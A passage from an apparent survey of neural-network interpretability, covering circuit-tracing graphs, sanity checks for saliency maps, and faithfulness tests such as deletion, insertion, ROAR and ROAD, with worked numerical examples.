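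This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 nodes. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step, the state or country, for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. For two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and for the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the supernodes it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

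Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and picked which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 81% of the time for the automatic groups, which were made from the top 50 features, and 67% of the time for the human ones. This test favors the automatic groups because the method formed them from the descriptions of those features. A second test used passages of text instead, and both kinds of group scored 82%.

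The method ignores each feature's layer, position and edges, which are most of what the graph adds to a list of active features. On arithmetic problems, its groups were too coarse to show the known structure. This makes sense because features for 6 + 9 and for a sum ending in 5 have similar descriptions but differ in their place in the calculation.

When labels are easy to produce, researchers can search many graphs for something unexpected. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia sentences, had another language model choose ten, and judged two interesting. In one, the model being studied predicted "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North", and its features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When they let it continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had represented the river in advance.

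### Images and diffusion models

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images as well as text. They trained a transcoder for each layer and computed edges as before. Labeling is harder with images because the model turns a picture into 256 image tokens, and highlighting one doesn't tell a reader what is in it. They therefore added a heatmap of the image region behind each token, made with attention rollout. Rollout gives the same map whatever the output, so the heatmap shows where a token's information may have come from, but not which part of that information the feature used.

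Yang and colleagues found that only the higher layers had features that combined a visual and a verbal concept. They had people draw the final diagrams because they still considered human annotation the most accurate method. They ran their interventions on a version of Gemma with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, so the results show that the diagrams describe this replacement model but are weaker evidence about Gemma itself.

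A diffusion model turns noise into an image over several steps, so it has no next token to explain. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) instead starts from one feature of the image generator FLUX.1, such as a feature for a cat's eyes, at one position and one step. It decomposes the feature's pre-activation, which stays informative even when the feature is off, so the graph can show what kept the feature inactive. The graph explains only that feature, not the whole image.

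A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature can be active at hundreds of positions. Mazur and colleagues add up each feature's contributions over positions, which reduces the number of nodes about tenfold but can cause positive and negative contributions at different positions to cancel. They keep a map of where each feature was active, so a reader can at least see which positions to examine.

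They used the graphs to choose which features to change when the model kept giving an object its usual color despite the prompt. In ten of their experiments, annotators compared pictures made with and without an intervention, not knowing which was which. With the same number of features changed, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often than changing the target feature alone, and ruined the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together with the target.

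## Does an attribution map depend on what the model has learned?

Every attribution method described so far returns numbers for any network, including one with random weights. If a method produces nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one, the map can't explain what the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea that researchers still use.

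### Randomizing weights and labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer that produces the logits and working down toward the input. After each step, it compares the new map with the original. A variant randomizes only one layer.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. These labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorize them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

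Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps. They ran both tests on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the signed values
- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches
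- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps

All four came out almost exactly 0 when they compared a gradient map with random noise.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
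| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still highlights the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed the first test. SmoothGrad passed, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that its map turns into a noisy drawing of the image's edges rather than pure noise.

For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps whether the weights were trained or completely random, so a doctor would have had no reason to trust one map more than the other.

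Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a bug in the original code, which kept the maps from changing when the test reached the early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. Their corrected maps still stay the same when the last layer is randomized, so the method fails the test, but less badly than the original figures show.

Gradient × input gave a mixed result because multiplying by the input blanks the background whatever the gradients are. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, with zeros for the background and ones for a digit. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −1, 2 and −4, the products are 0, 0, 2 and −4. If a random network's gradients are −2, 5, −3 and 1, the products are 0, 0, −3 and 1. The signs are reversed, but both maps show the digit on a blank background. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this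 by multiplying images by random numbers, which produced similar pictures.

Convolution has a similar effect on edges. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which detectors around it are on. That pattern is constant within a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces images that look much like some attribution maps.

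### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why guided backpropagation fails. They proved that in a network with a single convolutional layer of many random filters, guided backpropagation produces approximately the input image, regardless of the class.

A filter's detector is on only if the filter has a positive dot product with the patch of image in front of it. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are on, but only those with a positive weight toward the class. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and four filters are on:

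| Filter | Weight toward "cat" | Weight toward "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation adds the first and third filters for "cat" and the second and fourth for "dog". Both sums are (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The true gradient also includes the negative weights, so here everything cancels. With real random weights, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise.

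The copy is accurate only if there are many filters relative to the size of the patch each one covers. Convolutional filters cover small patches, so they need fewer. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a more recognizable picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 neurons.

Trained filters ignore many patches that contain no edges, so the background drops out of the map and the network appears to have singled out the object. Yet in a trained VGG-16, the maps for different classes were almost identical. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. The deconvolution method behaves similarly in networks with max pooling.

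Nie and colleagues' argument for trained networks is looser than their proof for random ones, because it relies on the observation that different neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similarly distributed weights. Their experiments are consistent with the argument. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the layers after them, the map stayed about the same. So a guided backpropagation map reflects which patches the network's convolutional layers have learned to respond to, but it shows little about how the network chose the class.

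### Relevance rules that converge

In a popular variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron passes relevance back only to the inputs that raised its sum. Sixt and colleagues showed that this relevance gradually loses its connection to the class as it moves back through the layers.

Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. The "cat" logit gives all its relevance to the first neuron, and the "dog" logit to the second. In the table, a cosine similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical apart from overall brightness.

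| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.92 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

In general, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Then for any relevance v from the later layers,

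Cv = (γᵀv) c

The later layers affect only the number γᵀv, which scales the map, and displays usually rescale maps anyway.

Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. They started with random relevance at a late layer, sent it back, and measured how similar the results became. All the modified backward passes they tried reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT, the basic LRP rule, and one unusual setting of LRP on VGG-16. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The structural similarity (SSIM) was close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

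Negative relevance prevents this convergence. The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT both keep negative relevance, and DeepLIFT also lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted. A common compromise is to use the basic rule in the last layers and another rule in the convolutional layers, but this only partly helped. On VGG-16, the later layers could then change the brightness of whole regions of the map but not the details within them.

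*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a broader theory with milder assumptions. It also covers guided backpropagation, which is not a product of non-negative matrices.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard image collections usually have one kind of object per picture, so a map that highlights the only object looks right for any class. They also accept that the failure may do little harm in some applications. For example, maps of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans may need only low-level features, because the disease affects the whole brain and there is no competing evidence to separate.

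### What the checks can and can't tell

A method can fail the check because of the task it was tested on. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so a random network and a trained one might both respond mainly to the digit, and a correct method would then give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed comparing the networks over several tasks. If S(x; M) is the map for image x and model M, the effect of training is

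Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

where Mₜ is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random one. The original test uses a single natural task.

In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two lists. The correct map should highlight the espresso and not the baboon. Guided backpropagation passed this test because, like the gradient, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network.

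This result is compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation ignores the class, because the studies changed different things. Yona and Greenfeld changed what the network had learned, and its convolutional layers may well have stopped responding to baboons. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the class being explained. A method can be sensitive to the first change and almost unaffected by the second. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists of example maps judged by eye, although they knew what the correct maps should show.

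Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80 and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Running it twice on the same network would expose it, but this wouldn't work for gradients, which look like noise and yet come out the same every time. So the check favors noisy methods, and a low similarity doesn't show that one method is better than another.

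The order of randomization matters too. In a network g(φ(x)), φ is the early layers and g is the later ones. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank before and after g is randomized. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they randomized everything above layer 12. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations around each layer, and randomizing one layer left many of the logits close to their old values. A faithful map should stay similar there too. This may partly explain why guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on randomization checks but do better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients in tests that cover parts of the image.

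These objections weaken the check as a way to rank methods. They don't apply to the finding that some methods give the same map for every class, because Sixt and colleagues observed this in intact networks.

Whether a method passes the check can also depend on how one processes the map. Binder and colleagues cite work in which Integrated Gradients fails with absolute values and passes with signed ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized, and that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to the randomization. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a newer kind of image model and found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. Anyone who reports a pass should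 therefore name the similarity measure and say whether the map kept its signs.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Rearranging the pixels of a passing method's maps in a fixed, arbitrary order leaves the rank correlation between the trained and random versions unchanged, so the scrambled method also passes, even though its maps point to the wrong places.

### Shifting the input

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network to cancel its effect. Such shifts can occur in practice, since one program may store black as 0 and another as 1.

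Let f = 2x₁ + x₂ and g = 2x₁ + x₂ − 3. When both inputs are raised by 1, g gives the same output that f gives for the original inputs. For example, f gives 5 at (1, 3), and g gives 5 at the shifted input (2, 4).

| Method | Map for f | Map for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (2, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | (2, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the input | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

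In the second and third rows, the map changes although the picture and the answer don't. The last row suggests that the problem comes from treating zero as a neutral value, since zero no longer stands for black after the shift. A designer can avoid this by choosing a picture as the baseline, such as a black image, and converting it to numbers the same way as the input.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that maps can also change when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice.

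### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem on a larger scale, since attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and even methods based on interventions can give plausible explanations of random networks.

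The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that needs a test and a measure of uncertainty. The basic test has three steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and score how well the explanation fits.
2. Do the same for B random versions of the network.
3. Compute p = (1 + the number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random versions does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Instead of randomizing every weight, researchers can randomize one block of layers, rotate the activations or shuffle the labels, depending on the question they want to answer.

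The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. With the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random versions only at the middle layers. With the language model Pythia-160M, probes for the location of a named place explained about 45% of the variation using just the token vectors, before any layer had processed them. Probes on the trained model's last layers still clearly beat those on the random versions, so some results do pass the test.

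Some information survives random layers, as in Binder and colleagues' objection. The paper acknowledges that the layers that fail the test may well contain information about parts of speech. For those layers, the test shows only that training didn't detectably add to that information.

The test is harder to apply to attribution maps. The paper suggests scoring a map by how well it correlates with the measured effects of interventions. But a good attribution method should also describe a random network accurately. For a weighted sum, gradient × input with a reference of zero is exact whatever the weights are. The trained and random versions would therefore all score perfectly, p would be 1, and a correct map would fail the test. To avoid this, the score would have to measure something specific to the trained network's task.

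According to the paper, a deeper problem is that several explanations can fit equally well. Suppose two units A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" both predict every output correctly. Setting B to 1 while the input is 0 shows that the first explanation is incomplete, because the output becomes 1 and an explanation that mentions only A can't predict that.

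The paper also answers several likely objections. One is that better methods will solve the problem, but many of the fixes so far, such as comparisons with random networks, are themselves statistical. Another is that we should choose the simplest explanation that fits, but A alone and B alone are equally simple. Engineers might judge an explanation only by whether it is useful, but they would still need a comparison to rule out that a measured benefit was due to chance.

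The rule exempts exploratory work that looks for hypotheses. Someone could browse an activation atlas for ideas without running a test, but would need to run one before claiming that the network works as the atlas suggests.

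## Does changing what a map marks change the output?

A map can pass the randomization checks and still mark the wrong pixels, as the scrambled maps in the previous section would. A more direct test is to erase the pixels the map marks and run the network again. If the network relied on those pixels, its score should fall. Researchers test features in attribution graphs in a similar way. However, as with occlusion, erasing pixels also damages the image, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

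### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues, who also developed RISE, introduced the two standard tests in 2018. Both rank the pixels or patches from highest to lowest attribution. *Deletion* replaces them in that order with a reference, such as black, gray or a blurred copy of the image, and records the class probability after each step. *Insertion* starts from the reference image and restores the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the area under either curve as the average probability over the N steps:

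area = (1/N) Σ f(Iₖ), summed over k = 1 to N

where Iₖ is the image after k steps. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Suppose a network gives "labrador" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a labrador with four patches: head, body, ball and lawn. One map ranks the patches in that order, and a second map reverses it.

| Patches changed | Deletion, first map | Insertion, first map | Deletion, reversed map | Insertion, reversed map |
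|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first map does better on both tests. But both areas depend only on the order of the patches, so a map that scored the head 100 and the body 1 would get the same result as one that scored them 2 and 1. The tests therefore don't show whether the relative sizes of two contributions are accurate.

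### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The equivalents for text come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let p(x) be the probability of the model's answer on the full text x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

For example, a model might give a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and the explanation might highlight "superb". If the probability is 0.3 without that word and 0.85 with that word alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficiency is easy to misread because lower is better. Gu and colleagues define it for images as the score on the retained regions, so higher is better in their work.

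The two measures can disagree when a text repeats itself. If the review also called the film "wonderful", removing "superb" might barely change the answer, even though the model used both words. Comprehensiveness would then be low, but sufficiency would still look good.

### Missing evidence or a damaged image?

A fall in confidence could mean that the network lost evidence it needed, or only that damage such as gray holes or missing adjectives disrupted its processing.

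Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

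### Remove and retrain

This result is also the basis of Hooker and colleagues' remedy, *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

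Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). The networks' accuracy on unaltered images was 76.68%, 66.65% and 84.54%, respectively. They evaluated 18 methods of ranking pixels, which took 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each. The table compares the main groups of methods with a random ranking.

| Ranking | Versions | Compared with random |
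|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation | 3 | Worse |
| SmoothGrad applied to each | 3 | Worse |
| Each of the three, squared | 3 | Slightly better |
| SmoothGrad-Squared applied to each | 3 | Far better |
| VarGrad applied to each | 3 | Far better |

The three basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal on all three collections, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradient is 3 on one noisy copy and −3 on another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 9. So part of the failure may come from how the basic methods rank negative values. A strongly negative pixel comes last in a signed ranking, so ROAR leaves it in the image.

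Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. It used the small images of CIFAR-10 because the same experiment on ImageNet would have taken too long. Integrated Gradients also did poorly in this experiment, while Grad-CAM and the paper's own pruning methods did best.

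A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. If two patches contain the same information and the original network uses only one, a correct map marks that one. After ROAR removes that patch, the retrained network can learn to use the other, so accuracy stays the same and the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues expected to spot such cases by a sudden fall in accuracy once all the redundant pixels were gone.

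Hooker and colleagues showed on artificial data that the two tests can disagree. They generated 16 variables, of which only four depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. They deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important, then removed variables in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone. They concluded that ROAR, the test with retraining, had correctly exposed a bad ranking.

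The formula for their data allows another interpretation, in which both tests are correct. All 16 variables contain a shared source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four, so deletion correctly shows that the original model depends on the 12. ROAR's result is also correct, because a new model can cancel the noise using the four alone. Deletion tests what the trained model depends on, which is what an attribution map is supposed to describe, while ROAR tests where the data contain information about the label.

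### The advantage of blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a map can improve its ROAR score, even though the blur has no access to the network and so can't add any information about it.

The proof uses an image of two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, whose label is the value of the first. A map marks the first pixel half of the time and the second pixel the other half, depending on what the network relied on. After ROAR erases the marked pixel, a new network can reach 75% accuracy. If every map marks the first pixel instead, accuracy drops to 50%, which is a better score under ROAR even though the maps no longer depend on the network.

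They then blurred real maps in two ways, testing each blur on three image collections, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons for each blur. A Gaussian blur improved the average score in 76 comparisons, and a filter that spreads out the largest values improved it in 74. Only Grad-CAM gave inconclusive results, probably because its maps are already coarse.

A comparison of two random rankings makes the cause clear. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues erased either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained:

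| Area erased | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR, even though neither ranking contains any information about the network. This is because a network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbors, but not a whole missing head.

This weakens Hooker and colleagues' comparison with random pixels. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to erase whole objects while the other methods erased more scattered pixels, so those two may have done best partly because of the shape of their maps. An equally blurry random map would be a fairer baseline. Blurring doesn't necessarily make a map worse, since it may gather scattered evidence into a more useful ranking.

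### Filling in the missing pixels

Rong and colleagues identified another information leak in 2022. A very accurate map could get a bad score, because if it marks a bird exactly, ROAR leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network can recognize the species from its outline.

Their alternative, *ROAD* (Remove And Debias), hides the hole by filling each erased pixel with a blend of its surroundings plus a little noise. The filled image is closer to an ordinary photograph, so retraining is no longer necessary. Domeniconi and colleagues use a version that erases pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and averages the difference:

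ROAD = average over k of [ f(least important k erased) − f(most important k erased) ]

where k is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. If filling in the patches gave the same probabilities as in the labrador example, the differences after one, two and three patches would be 0.9 − 0.4, 0.8 − 0.2 and 0.6 − 0.1. They average 0.53 for the first map and −0.53 for the reversed one.

ROAD reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Blending works well for small gaps, but a picture of a dog with its head blended into the lawn is still unusual. Blurry maps also keep their advantage under ROAD, because neighboring pixels can restore a scattered gap almost perfectly. When Song and colleagues repeated their 81 comparisons on ROAD, Gaussian blur improved the score in 78.

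### Planting the evidence

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by building images in which only certain pixels reveal the label. Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes shared the same pool of backgrounds, so a network couldn't use the background to tell them apart. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, and any map that marked the background was wrong.

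They also used the dataset to evaluate faithfulness scores. For ten attribution methods and four networks, they measured how closely each map matched the true shape, then checked which score best predicted that match. *Average Drop*, a popular score for Grad-CAM and related methods, was the worst predictor. The best was *ARCC*, their own score, which combines ROAD with two other measures. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, Average Drop was again the worst, and ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

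The planted answer marks where the evidence is, but the network may use only part of that evidence. For example, it might tell a square from a triangle by one corner. A map that marked only that corner would be faithful but would match the full shape poorly. The test is therefore much better at detecting maps that mark the background than at ranking maps that all mark the shape.

### Trivial maps with good scores

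Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, scaled to between 0 and 1, and measures how much the class probability falls. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

An older combined score, *ADCC*, is meant to prevent this by adding two measures to Average Drop. *Complexity* is the average value of the map, so it penalizes maps that mark everything. *Coherency* is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − Average Drop.

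Domeniconi and colleagues got around it with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying by this map merely darkens the picture, which most classifiers tolerate. Suppose the probability falls by 10%. Complexity is 0.5, and coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every image, so

ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this map scored comparably to real attribution methods on Average Drop and ADCC but low on ROAD and ARCC. Anyone who proposes a new faithfulness score could run the same check in an afternoon, and researchers shouldn't use a score that fails it to decide which method to trust.

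### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Attribution methods often mark different parts of the same input. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) gave this problem its name. The problem is more serious because faithfulness tests also give conflicting results about which map to believe.

Poolpol and colleagues examined this with a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran deletion on 116 test scans, removing patches in four ways. They replaced a patch with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan, or they used *attention masking*, which stops the transformer from reading the patch. The table shows the deletion area (lower is better) for three methods and a random order. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention rollout with the gradients of the class score, and HiResCAM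 is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over positions.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the random order does about as well as any method and slightly better than HiResCAM. The black value was far outside the range of the test scans, so any black patch disrupted the network. Attention masking separates the methods from the random order much more clearly and seems the best choice for transformers. However, a network trained on whole scans may still respond oddly to one with parts missing.

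The ranking of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout changes from column to column, but their confidence intervals overlap, so those changes mean little. The gap between these two and HiResCAM is more informative. HiResCAM fixes a known weakness of Grad-CAM and still does worse here. Grad-CAM's maps were also more diffuse, at least in the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, so the advantage of blurry maps could partly explain the gap.

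The comparison also depends on whether a method explains a particular class. Attention rollout gives one map for all classes, which is a disadvantage when the test measures the probability of one class. To compensate, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than plain attention rollout's 0.413. They also switched to absolute gradients for these averaged maps, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change.

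These results all come from one network, so the ranking may not carry over to others. The network's accuracy is low, at 57%, but this doesn't invalidate a faithfulness test, because a map should describe a poor network as accurately as a good one.

### A benchmark for segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an explanation has to account for a whole region. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) use the average probability of the class inside the region as a score and run two deletion tests. They erase the top 20% of pixels inside the region, which should lower the score, and separately erase the top 20% outside it. They treat a large change in the second test as a fault, which they call leakage. That is debatable, because a network might recognize a boat partly by the water around it,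 and a faithful map would then mark the water.

The tests also measured insertion and stability, which is the correlation between maps before and after small changes to the image. They covered three networks and two photo collections, Pascal VOC and SBD. The table compares a gradient method with one that masks the squares of a 14-by-14 grid and records how far the score falls.

| | Gradient, SBD | Masking, SBD | Gradient, VOC | Masking, VOC |
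|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative fall when erasing inside the region | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Insertion gain | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Stability | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The masking method does clearly better on deletion but worse on every other test. Part of its advantage on deletion comes from how it makes its map, which is by covering regions and measuring the same score that the deletion test measures. Sakib and colleagues' own method combines the masking and gradient maps. It beat the gradient method on deletion in all 17 runs, as expected given that it adds the masking results.

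### Where methods stand on vision transformers

Newer methods optimize the test scores directly. Schinagl and colleagues developed AHA, which trains a second network to produce maps with a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so during training they replace the sort with a smooth approximation. They compared AHA with other methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ViT-B/16, and averaged the results over black, gray and blurred references.

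| Method | Optimized for | Deletion | Insertion | Average Drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Neither test | 0.29 | 0.50 | 84% | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither test | 0.19 | 0.55 | 23% | 0.25 |
| LeGrad | Neither test | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20% | 0.006 |
| TIS | Neither, but it scores sets of removed tokens | 0.14 | 0.64 | 11% | 1.2 |
| MDA | Deletion and insertion, for each image | 0.16 | 0.61 | 49% | 13.6 |
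| AHA | Deletion and insertion, in training | 0.14 | 0.61 | 16% | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra steps per image | Deletion and insertion | 0.12 | 0.65 | 12% | 0.55 |

AHA's speed is an advantage, though each new classifier needs its own training run. Its lead in faithfulness is harder to judge. TIS matches or beats the basic version of AHA on insertion and Average Drop without optimizing either test. MDA does well on the tests it optimizes but badly on Average Drop, which depends on the size of the map's values as well as their order. Grad-CAM comes last here, although it was among the best methods on the breast scans.

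Schinagl and colleagues recognize the danger of optimizing for a test. If AHA adjusted single pixels during training, it could learn which tiny patterns confuse the classifier instead of which parts of the image the classifier uses. They therefore train AHA on larger regions of varying size, and report that it also does well on ROAD, which it wasn't trained on.

Optimizing for one test can also make a map worse on another. In Gu and colleagues' main experiments, their search method TRACE looks only for regions that are sufficient on their own, which score well on insertion. On the image model CLIP RN101, starting a greedy search from TRACE's mask raised the insertion area from 0.668 to 0.685, but it also raised the deletion area, where lower is better, from 0.046 to 0.072. Redundant evidence could produce this pattern. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the answer, a map can rank one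 ear first and the other last and still get a perfect insertion score, but deleting regions in that order has no effect until both ears are gone.

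## What are the mathematical limits of attribution?

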